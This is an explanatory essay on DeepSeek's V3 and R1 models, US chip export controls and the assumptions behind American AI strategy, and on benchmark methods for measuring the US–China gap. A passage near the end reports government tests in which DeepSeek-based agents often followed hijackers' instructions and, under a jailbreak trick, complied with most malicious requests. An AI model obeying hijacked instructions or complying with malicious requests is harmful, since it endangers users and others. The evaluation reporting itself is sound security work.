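# The DeepSeek releases of 2024–2025 as a test of US strategic assumptions

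## What did DeepSeek release, and why did it startle Washington?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a second model, R1, which was built on V3, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored about as high on several well-known tests as o1, then the strongest reasoning model sold by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. DeepSeek achieved this while the United States was enforcing export controls that restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It also reported that training V3 had cost less than $6 million. People in Washington immediately disagreed about whether anything had gone wrong and, if so, what.

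High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer model, owns DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in 2015 and started DeepSeek in 2023. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes much of DeepSeek's skill to its hedge-fund origins, since firms that compete on trading speed run their own data centres and tune them obsessively. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced AI chips in the world, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, owned as many A100s.

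### The models

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a vast amount of text, split into words and fragments of words (tokens), and adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. V2, which DeepSeek released in May 2024, had 236 billion parameters. V3 had 671 billion, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost double V2's training data according to The Decoder's *Deepseek-V3 emerges as China's most powerful open-source language model to date*. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* (2024) that DeepSeek published V3's weights on 25 December without documentation, a day before the paper.

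V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources new AI model with 671B parameters* (2024) describes this design as a set of smaller networks with a router that sends each input to the ones best suited to it. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, which greatly reduces the amount of arithmetic.

Training V3 still took about 2.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to some 318 years on a single chip, and no single chip has enough memory to hold the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek took the usual approach of linking many chips, in this case 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, and finished pretraining in under two months. Each chip in such a cluster handles part of the model or the data and must constantly exchange results with the others, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. Training speed therefore depends on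 the links as well as the chips, and American rule-makers tried to limit the speed of both.

Pretraining alone produces a model that often fails on problems with many steps. In September 2024 OpenAI showed o1, a reasoning model. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. This training scores the model's attempts and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI published little about its method. The policy researcher Dean Ball recalled in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (2025) that many observers had assumed the method was years ahead of any foreign competitor's.

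Two months later, on 20 November, DeepSeek opened R1-Lite-Preview to users of its website. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2024) said the model performed at the level of o1-preview, OpenAI's early version of o1, on two mathematics benchmarks, and promised to release the weights later. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported DeepSeek's figures on how longer reasoning improved the model's accuracy. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, accuracy rose from 21 percent with fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 66.7 percent with more than 100,000.

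The full R1 came with a recipe. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from V3's pretrained base and gave it problems with checkable answers. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A program compared mathematical answers with the known result and ran computer code against test cases. The training algorithm then scored each attempt against its own group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

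Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. No one shows the model a worked solution during this stage.

R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained only in this way, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, according to a later revision of the paper. As training went on, its answers grew longer and it increasingly rechecked its own steps. The answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team therefore added thousands of readable examples at the start, a further round of training on selected answers, and a second stretch of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.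 According to the revised paper, the whole reasoning stage took 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s, roughly a twentieth of what V3, the base model, had needed.

DeepSeek released V3 and R1 as open-weight models, which means anyone may download the trained parameters and run them. It kept R1's training data private. DeepSeek (2025) issued R1 under the MIT licence, which allows users to modify the model and sell products built on it, and explicitly invited them to train other models on its output. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. DeepSeek had itself used R1 in this way to improve six smaller models from the Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. Ball pointed out that some of the small versions could run on a good laptop, and that Meta was the only American company releasing frontier models (the most capable ones publicly available at the time)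 with open weights.

Guo and colleagues compare R1's scores with o1's. The scores for V3 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the reasoning training, show how much that training added.

| Test | R1 | o1 | V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, %) | 79.8 | 79.2 | 39.2 | 9.3 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2029 | 2061 | 1134 | 759 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs, %) | 49.2 | 48.9 | 42.0 | 38.8 |
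| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 71.5 | 75.7 | 59.1 | 49.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing, %) | 53.3 | 61.7 | 49.6 | 16.0 |
| SimpleQA (recall of obscure facts, %) | 30.1 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.2 |

It is fair to say that R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, but o1 kept a small lead on science questions and a large one on factual recall. DeepSeek tested its own model but copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it found o1 hard to access from mainland China. The 2024 AIME took place before V3's knowledge cutoff of July 2024, so its problems could have been in the training text. Guo and colleagues filtered out matching passages but acknowledged that their filter could not catch paraphrases.

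### Which chips DeepSeek could lawfully buy

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the first broad American rule on AI chips. It restricted only chips that passed two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and its new H100 passed both. According to CSIS, which spoke to officials, the government expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and expected Nvidia to need several years to design a better chip that complied.

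Nvidia quickly adapted its chips to the export rule by slowing the links between them and leaving their processing power almost unchanged. It turned finished A100s into A800s by blowing tiny fuses already on the chip, and made the H800 by slightly re-engineering the H100. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that Nvidia reduced the link speed of both to 400 gigabytes per second, below the rule's limit of 600. Chinese companies could then legally buy chips close to the best in the world.

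Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. The government fixed it in October 2023 with a revised rule that barred the A800 and H800 by dropping the link-speed test and relying on computing performance, as TechSpot's *Nvidia stock falls after US government restricts export of H800* reported. Companies were to have 30 days' notice. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia had been trying to bring forward some deliveries due in 2024, but the government cut the notice period short and told the company the rule applied immediately.

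Nvidia then announced the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory. That combination suits running a finished model (inference) better than training a new one.

| Nvidia chip | When Nvidia could lawfully sell it to China |
|---|---|
| A100 | Until autumn 2022 |
| H100 | Never |
| A800, H800 | From late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H20 | After the October 2023 revision, and still in January 2025 |

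So DeepSeek could have assembled the cluster it described for V3 without anyone breaking American law, if it got the H800s within that window of about a year. Whether it also had H100s is disputed. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, reported that High-Flyer and DeepSeek together had at least 10,000 of them. The analyst Ben Thompson observed that many of V3's engineering tricks make most sense on chips with slow links. That is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but it doesn't show what other chips the company owned.

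The Biden administration issued the last piece of its policy, the AI Diffusion Framework, on 15 January 2025, five days before R1. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy advanced chips without a licence. Most other countries faced caps on total computing power, with a scheme for approved data centres. Licence applications for China, Russia and North Korea would be refused by default. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from getting chips in third countries or renting them there through cloud services. The framework could not affect chips that DeepSeek already held, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

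### 20 to 29 January 2025

- 20 January: DeepSeek released R1 on the day of President Trump's second inauguration.
- 24 January: R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers. The ranking was one that corrects for length and formatting. Unlike the benchmark scores, these votes did not come from DeepSeek.
- 26 January: DeepSeek's app stood first among free downloads on Apple's American App Store, just ahead of ChatGPT.
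- 27 January: Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, which took more than $600 billion off the company's value in a day. Trump, speaking to House Republicans in Florida, called the release a wake-up call for American industry.
- 29 January: Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told a Senate committee that DeepSeek had found ways around the chip controls. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models".

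R1 caused alarm more because of who had built it and when than because of its absolute ability. OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3. But Ball noted that DeepSeek was the first company to publicly match o1, ahead of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He added that some observers had expected more than two years of export controls to leave Chinese developers far behind. CSIS analysts were surprised that the technical gains came from a Chinese laboratory, and from a team that had studied and trained almost entirely in China, but not by the gains themselves.

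### Four readings

Within days, four explanations were circulating. A person could hold more than one, and Ball's essay of 28 January combined parts of three.

Some commentators concluded that US export controls had failed, since they were meant to keep China away from the frontier of AI and a Chinese company had reached it, or nearly. Others went further and blamed the controls for the result. The law professor Angela Zhang argued that by limiting access to chips, Washington had pushed Chinese engineers to find the efficiencies that made V3 possible.

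Supporters of the controls argued that DeepSeek had trained on chips that the flawed 2022 rule failed to block, so its success was a reason to close loopholes sooner. Ball expected the gap between the two countries to widen again as American companies installed Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips. Supporters could also quote Liang, who had said in July 2024 that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

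Developers everywhere had been cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability, year after year. CSIS cited an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms alone reduced that requirement by a factor of three each year. If so, someone could be expected to produce a model like V3 at about that time and cost. American companies could also copy DeepSeek's published techniques and run them on far more chips.

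One claim was that the models were copied. OpenAI's statement of 29 January suggested this, as did V3's answers when asked what it was. Users had already noticed that it often identified itself as a model made by OpenAI. Ball took this as a strong sign that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues later gave a more innocent explanation, writing that V3's pretraining text came from ordinary web pages and e-books and that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

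## What was American strategy assuming before January 2025?

The Biden administration set out its strategy on Chinese AI in speeches, a presidential memorandum and a series of export rules. It did not publish a list of the assumptions behind the strategy, so readers have to infer most of them from what officials said and did. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, had developed a method for this kind of inference about thirty years earlier.

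### How a plan rests on an assumption

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies what an organisation does or plans to do. The definition does not depend on whether the assertion is true, because planners often mistake judgements for facts.

An assumption is load-bearing if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly on finding it false. An assumption can concern an important subject and still not meet this test. For example, the US Army's 1990 draft doctrine assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. The Army had spent heavily on preparing for this, but it would operate in much the same way if it fought alone, so little depended on the assumption. The doctrine also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective. This assumption was load-bearing,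 because the Army would have needed a different doctrine if the weapons were ineffective.

An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of a dinner for two. The dinner can't happen unless the guest is free, so the guest's availability is always load-bearing, but it is very vulnerable on a first date and fairly safe on a spouse's birthday. Planners should concentrate on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. They choose signposts, which are observable events that show such an assumption is weakening. They also act to keep the assumption true (by booking the table) and prepare for its failure (by arranging to borrow a neighbour's car).

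Implicit assumptions are the hardest to find and usually the most useful. Dewar and colleagues advise looking for real choices in a plan, such as emphasising attack over defence, and asking what would have to be true for each choice to be right. There may also be an implicit assumption where a plan depends on something and its writers never discuss what to do without it. In the Army's doctrine the team found 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit. Of the nine it printed as a sample, only the implicit ones were arguably load-bearing. Dewar's book describes a similar case from 1987, when the RAND team noticed that a proposed doctrine relied on a lasting American lead in long-range weapons without saying so. The discovery led to a revised doctrine that openly addressed the importance of keeping that lead.

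Inferring assumptions from a plan takes judgement, and two careful readers can infer different ones. Hindsight makes this worse, because anyone who knows about R1 will tend to find in the older documents the belief that R1 upset. Dated quotations offer some protection against this.

The AI Diffusion Framework fixed countries' chip allocations only for 2025 to 2027, but few beliefs about AI can be relied on for even three years.

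### 1. The US lead is measured in years

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave the speech that later accounts of the strategy usually quote. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He was talking about advanced logic and memory chips, and he did not say how many years the lead should be.

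Later summaries were less precise. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine" as trying to stay several generations ahead in semiconductors and AI. That is close to the policy Sullivan had said he was abandoning, and it adds AI to a goal he had set for chips. A column at the time, CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, more accurately described him as rejecting the old "sliding scale".

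Estimates of America's lead over China came from outside the government. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government on competition with China. In the Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023), he put China "a couple years behind", though he also predicted that China would win. In 2024 he told an AI exposition that America was two or three years ahead, "which in my world is an eternity", as Analytics India Magazine reported.

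Officials were more careful about the American lead. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated 24 October, Biden credited the country with a "head start" and warned that competitors were working hard to catch up. Sullivan presented the memorandum that day and said, in his *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), "Our lead is not guaranteed." After leaving office, he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington had for decades taken the American lead to be durable, perhaps even self-sustaining. That may describe the general mood, but in his own speeches he repeatedly said the reverse.

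The lead the strategy required depended on how people expected AI to develop. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many in Washington came to believe after ChatGPT's release that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at nearly all mental work) was close. They thought it would arrive suddenly and give the first country to have it a lasting advantage. For them, a lead of months rather than years left almost no margin for error. Sullivan described another camp, which expected progress to slow and thought putting existing AI to use would matter most. If that camp was right, a country could have the best models and still lose by adopting them slowly.

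### 2. Frontier ability requires very large amounts of the best chips

The belief officials stated with the least hesitation was that advanced AI depended on large amounts of computing power. The White House wrote in the October memorandum that AI development "depends heavily on computational resources", and Sullivan said that advanced AI "requires large volumes of advanced chips". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained the belief most fully. It said that training the most advanced models took large clusters of advanced chips, that leading developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and that they planned clusters many times larger by 2030.

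This belief explains why Washington chose to control chips. Schmidt said in November 2024 that nobody could contain software, because it leaks, but that he and others had thought it possible to limit hardware.

The claim has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a developer with more chips will build a better model than an equally skilled developer with fewer. This is enough to justify controls that slow a rival down. In the strong form, nobody can reach the frontier without some very large number of chips, and a government that hopes to keep a rival away from the frontier needs this to be true. The White House's own memorandum gave a reason to doubt that this number would stay fixed. It listed "compounding algorithmic improvements" first among the causes of recent progress, and better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability.

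### 3. Controls deny China those chips soon enough to matter

Sullivan's confidence in export controls in 2022 came partly from the sanctions on Russia. He said they had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and that controls could therefore wear down an adversary over time as well as block sales. Russia was a weak guide to China, which had its own chip factories and rich technology companies, and would have about a year to buy H800s.

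By January 2025 the Bureau was writing that export controls "can effectively regulate the global diffusion of advanced AI models". On the next page it cited credible reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. It had already revised its chip rules in October 2023, April 2024 and December 2024, and exporters would not have to comply with most of the new framework until 15 May. So officials knew that Chinese companies were getting around the controls. They assumed they could close the gaps before China gained much from them, and the timing was the weakest part of that assumption.

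The purpose of the controls had also broadened. According to the Bureau, the aim in October 2022 was to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced weapons modelling and AI. In the 2025 framework, the aim was to reduce the risk that "countries of concern" obtained the most advanced models at all. A strong model from a commercial laboratory is direct evidence of whether the controls achieved the later aim, but only indirect evidence of whether they achieved the original one.

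### 4. Chinese laboratories follow and do not innovate

Before R1, the best-known statement of the view that China trailed the United States in AI was *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding. They wrote that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and still "depend in large part on American research and technology", and argued that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead. Their claim was limited to the situation in mid-2023, and they did not argue that Chinese engineers were unable to invent.

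No official text quoted here goes even that far. The White House warned in its memorandum that foreign states were almost certainly trying to obtain American AI secrets through research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking, but a person can believe that and still think Chinese laboratories are inventive. Sullivan's later article is the clearest evidence that people in government held the stronger view. He wrote that Washington had seen China as a copycat, "adept at imitation, lagging on innovation", but he wrote this after R1, so it is weak evidence of what officials thought beforehand.

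Some prominent people had long said the opposite. According to an article in the China Leadership Monitor, Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison stressed China's growing strength in AI research in a report asking whether China was beating America to AI supremacy. The article argued that such accounts overrated the Chinese challenge.

This is the least well documented of the five assumptions. Although a country can restrict chips whether or not its rival is inventive, an inventive rival can look for ways to manage with fewer chips. If it succeeds, the strong form of the second assumption fails as well.

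### 5. The best models stay closed, so the lead can be kept

In the Diffusion Framework, the Bureau placed a new control on exporting the weights (trained parameters) of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The control applied to models whose training had taken at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Bureau reasoned that weights were the part of a model most worth guarding, since the design is often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer.

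The export control on AI model weights exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even above the control's threshold, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. There is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. But the exemption meant that each stronger open model would reduce the number of closed models the control covered, whoever released it. If an open model ever matched the best closed ones, the control would cover almost nothing.

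The Bureau therefore needed open models to remain less advanced than closed ones. Another law firm, King & Spalding, told clients that this had historically been the case, but cited a November 2024 *Time* article suggesting that the gap might be shrinking.

By a common estimate of six operations per active parameter for each training token, V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold the Bureau set for controls on closed models' weights. Such controls can only stop someone from taking a finished model, so they can't prevent a rival from training an equally good one and giving it away.

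### What would count as evidence against them

Officials stated these beliefs too vaguely for any of them to be easily proved wrong. Testing them requires choosing a quantity and usually a deadline, and both choices are matters of judgement. Twelve months is a lenient threshold for a lead "measured in years", since Schmidt had spoken of two or three years.

| Assumption | A version that evidence could contradict | Standing before R1 |
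|---|---|---|
| 1. Lead of years | Chinese models take more than 12 months to match each new level of ability that US models reach | Outside estimate; officials spoke of a lead but gave no length |
| 2. Very large amounts of the best chips | No developer matches the best existing model with less than a tenth of the compute used to train it | Official, stated with confidence |
| 3. Controls bite in time | Once a rule takes effect, Chinese developers cannot buy, rent or smuggle enough restricted chips, or close substitutes, to train a frontier model | Official, with known gaps |
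| 4. Followers only | US developers do not adopt important techniques that a Chinese laboratory published first | Never official policy |
| 5. Best models stay closed | The best open-weight model trails the best closed one by more than 12 months | Implied by the design of the 2025 rule |

The first assumption, a long lead, is the result the strategy was supposed to produce, and the other four are reasons for expecting it. If the lead turns out to be short, that alone does not show which reason was wrong. Much of the dispute over R1 was about which one to reject. People who said that export controls had failed were rejecting the third assumption, and people who stressed DeepSeek's efficiency were rejecting the strong form of the second. Those who thought DeepSeek had copied OpenAI could keep the fourth, but they had to give up the idea that closed weights were enough to protect a lead.

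### Doubts before R1

Eric Schmidt, the person most responsible for the figure of two or three years, withdrew it before R1 appeared. On 18 November 2024 he told a Harvard forum that the United States was falling behind China. According to The Harvard Crimson (2024), he said of the attempt to limit hardware that "it worked for a while", but that Chinese firms now seemed to have assembled enough chips. He said much the same to Bloomberg, in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. He had been convinced that China was two to two and a half years behind, but Chinese developers had then released models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, that rivalled the best American ones, which he "never thought would be possible". DeepSeek put its preview of R1 online two days after the Harvard forum.

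Schmidt deserves credit for changing his mind in public, but his explanation was less convincing. He told the forum that Chinese firms had matched American hardware with powerful chips of their own, but DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips. His estimates of the gap had also swung widely within about a year, and he did not say in any of these remarks how he measured it.

The same month, Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, published a more specific criticism, *Whack-a-Chip*. They argued that Chinese companies were getting restricted chips and also making up for weaker, legal ones with better software and model design. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which they linked to Nvidia's H20 chip. The second point is more troubling for the strategy, because the government can respond to smuggling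 with better enforcement, but that won't stop engineers from doing more with chips that are lawful to sell.

Officials also had doubts. In his October speech, Sullivan called the uncertainty about AI's development unprecedented and warned of "strategic surprise". But his remedies for falling behind were more talent, more chips, more electricity and faster adoption by the government. These measures strengthen the American position, so in Dewar's terms they shape the future more than they hedge against it. A hedge would have been a plan for what to do if a Chinese laboratory gave away a model close to the best American one.

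### The Rhodium Group's list

Within weeks of R1 the Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, tried a similar exercise. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* examines the Diffusion Framework and the Trump administration's emerging policy, and names five beliefs behind them:

- Chip controls will hold back China's own chip production and widen the American lead in hardware.
- Controls can confine Chinese AI competition to China's home market.
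- The United States can use its dominance in chips, software and cloud services to make other countries dependent on it.
- It can protect the billions that its companies invest in frontier models and stop rivals from free-riding on them.
- Demand for energy will grow in line with demand for AI and require a huge expansion of power supply.

Rhodium examined what supports each belief and what could undermine it. On chip production, it noted that Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies service machines already installed in Chinese factories. It cited a *Financial Times* report, based on anonymous sources, that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had raised the share of usable AI chips on one production line from 20 to 40 percent in a year. The press had also reported American limits on high-bandwidth memory, a component AI chips need, six months before they took effect, which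 gave the Chinese company Huawei time to stockpile.

On dependence, Rhodium argued that the framework partly undermined its own aim. It required American cloud companies to keep at least half their computing power at home and to place no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country, which limited the expansion that was supposed to tie those countries to the United States. On investment, Rhodium noted that DeepSeek was charging outside developers about 4 percent of OpenAI's price for a comparable reasoning model. OpenAI had lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion.

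Both lists cover hardware and closed models, but they make different claims about each. Rhodium's hardware belief is about the chips China can make, whereas the third assumption above is about the chips China can get from abroad. V3 is evidence only about chips from abroad, since DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800s. On closed models, Rhodium was mainly asking the commercial question of whether American companies could earn back what they had spent. A country could keep its technical lead, at least for a time, while its leading companies lost money.

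Rhodium left out the length of the lead and the need for very large numbers of chips. It did consider the need for chips, and concluded that DeepSeek had not refuted it because developers with more chips could use DeepSeek's techniques too. The beliefs it listed about foreign markets, dependence and energy are not among the five assumptions, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about any of them. R1's open weights are relevant, however, to the hope of confining Chinese competition to China. Rhodium thought the rapid adoption of those weights abroad had already undermined the expectation that developers everywhere would build on American models by default.

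## Had China caught up, and how is the gap measured?

China still trailed the United States in January 2025, but by months rather than years. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the last American model that Chinese developers clearly needed more than a year to match. For later models, estimates of the lag range from just over one month to about ten. The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests and partly because they use different methods to convert test scores into months.

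### From test scores to months

A single benchmark can't track the gap for long. The best models soon score close to 100 percent on an old test, a new one is often too hard to tell them apart, and developers rarely report results on the same set. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by fitting one statistical model to many benchmarks at once. Their approach resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. Every AI model gets one number for its capability, C. Every benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

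predicted score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model three units above it should score 95 percent. A benchmark with a steeper slope separates models of similar capability more sharply.

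Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by finding the values that best reproduced those scores. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, if other models' scores link the benchmarks.

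Epoch AI publishes a continually updated measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that reducing a model to one number loses information. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's models tended to show the opposite pattern. A country could therefore be level with another in one skill and a year behind in a different one, and the index would show only the average.

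Epoch converts scores to months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and counting back to the last leading American model that was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. By this measure, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model that led the index in those years was American.

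### Where R1 stood

DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, scores 139.3 on Epoch's index. That is above OpenAI's o1-preview (135.3) and the smaller o1-mini (136.4), both released on 12 September 2024, but below the full o1 (142.3), released on 5 December. The newest leading American models that R1 outscored were therefore 130 days old when it came out. This lag of 4.3 months is close to the smallest gap Epoch found.

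Counting from o1 instead, the first American model that was ahead of R1, gives a lag of only a month and a half. R1's score lies about halfway between o1-mini's and o1's, so three months is a reasonable compromise. None of these figures is precise. Epoch's confidence interval for R1 runs from 136.9 to 141.2 and overlaps with the intervals for both o1-mini and o1. (V3 scores 136.5, already level with o1-mini, but Epoch gives the same score to V3's improved version of March 2025, so it is a poor guide to where V3 stood in December.)

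R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics and programming but scored three points lower on the wider index. This gap is consistent with R1's weaker results on science and factual recall.

The first assumption, as restated earlier for testing, was that Chinese models take more than 12 months to match each new level American models reach. Epoch's published scores allow a rough check:

| American model | Released | Chinese model that reached its score | Released | Months |
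|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | First to pass it | May 2024 | 14 |
| o1 (142.3) | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (145.3) | July 2025 | 8 |
| o3 (147.3) | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | April 2026 | 8 |

If scores within one point of each other count as equal, the gap drops to about six months for o1 and to seven and a half months for o3.

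Only GPT-4 stayed ahead of Chinese models for 12 months. The 2023 estimate that America was a year ahead was therefore right, but Eric Schmidt's estimate of two or three years was too long even then. The table also suggests that R1's short lag was unusual, since Chinese developers later took about twice as long to match o3 and GPT-5.

A separate analysis of open-weight models found the same pattern by a simpler method. It compared the dates when closed and open models first crossed each score threshold on 17 benchmarks. The gap was smallest around R1's release and grew afterwards. By spring 2026, open models trailed by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Counting only Chinese open models made little difference from mid-2024 on. Developers reported many of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves, so the earlier part of the trend is less reliable.

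### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. It published its first results on DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1's May 2025 update and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

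Howard Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The comparison with V3.1 was fair, since it came out two weeks after GPT-5. R1 was seven months older than GPT-5, so R1's scores in the same report don't show how it compared with rival models at its release.

CAISI also looked at security, which a lag in months does not measure. Agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow a hijacker's instructions than those built on leading American models. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party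 narratives as the American models did.

In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had been the most capable Chinese model at its release in November, but was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Its results were very uneven. It narrowly beat GPT-5 on a high-school mathematics contest, by 93.1 percent to 91.8, but solved only 40 percent of the tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark where GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent.

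CAISI's report on Kimi included new scores for R1 that show how much the test set-up matters. In CAISI's tests, R1 scored 72.6 percent on graduate-level science questions, almost the same as the 71.5 percent DeepSeek had reported. It scored 25.4 percent on repairs to real software, about half DeepSeek's reported 49.2 percent. CAISI has since said that its scores on the software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and limits on how much text a model may produce.

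DeepSeek released V4, its first new generation since V3, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested the larger version, V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. It used a simpler relative of Epoch's method. Each model has a capability θ and each individual task a difficulty δ, with no slope:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ)

The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and under this formula they equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities. CAISI scaled the scores so that every 200 points triples the odds. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task should be about 12 times V4 Pro's (3^2.3 ≈ 12.5). Allowing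 for the error CAISI gives on each score, the true ratio could be anywhere from 10 to 16.

An easy test can make a large difference in ability look small. V4 Pro should succeed about 7 percent of the time on tasks where GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time, but 89 percent of the time on tasks where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99 percent of the time.

| Benchmark (% solved) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
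| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
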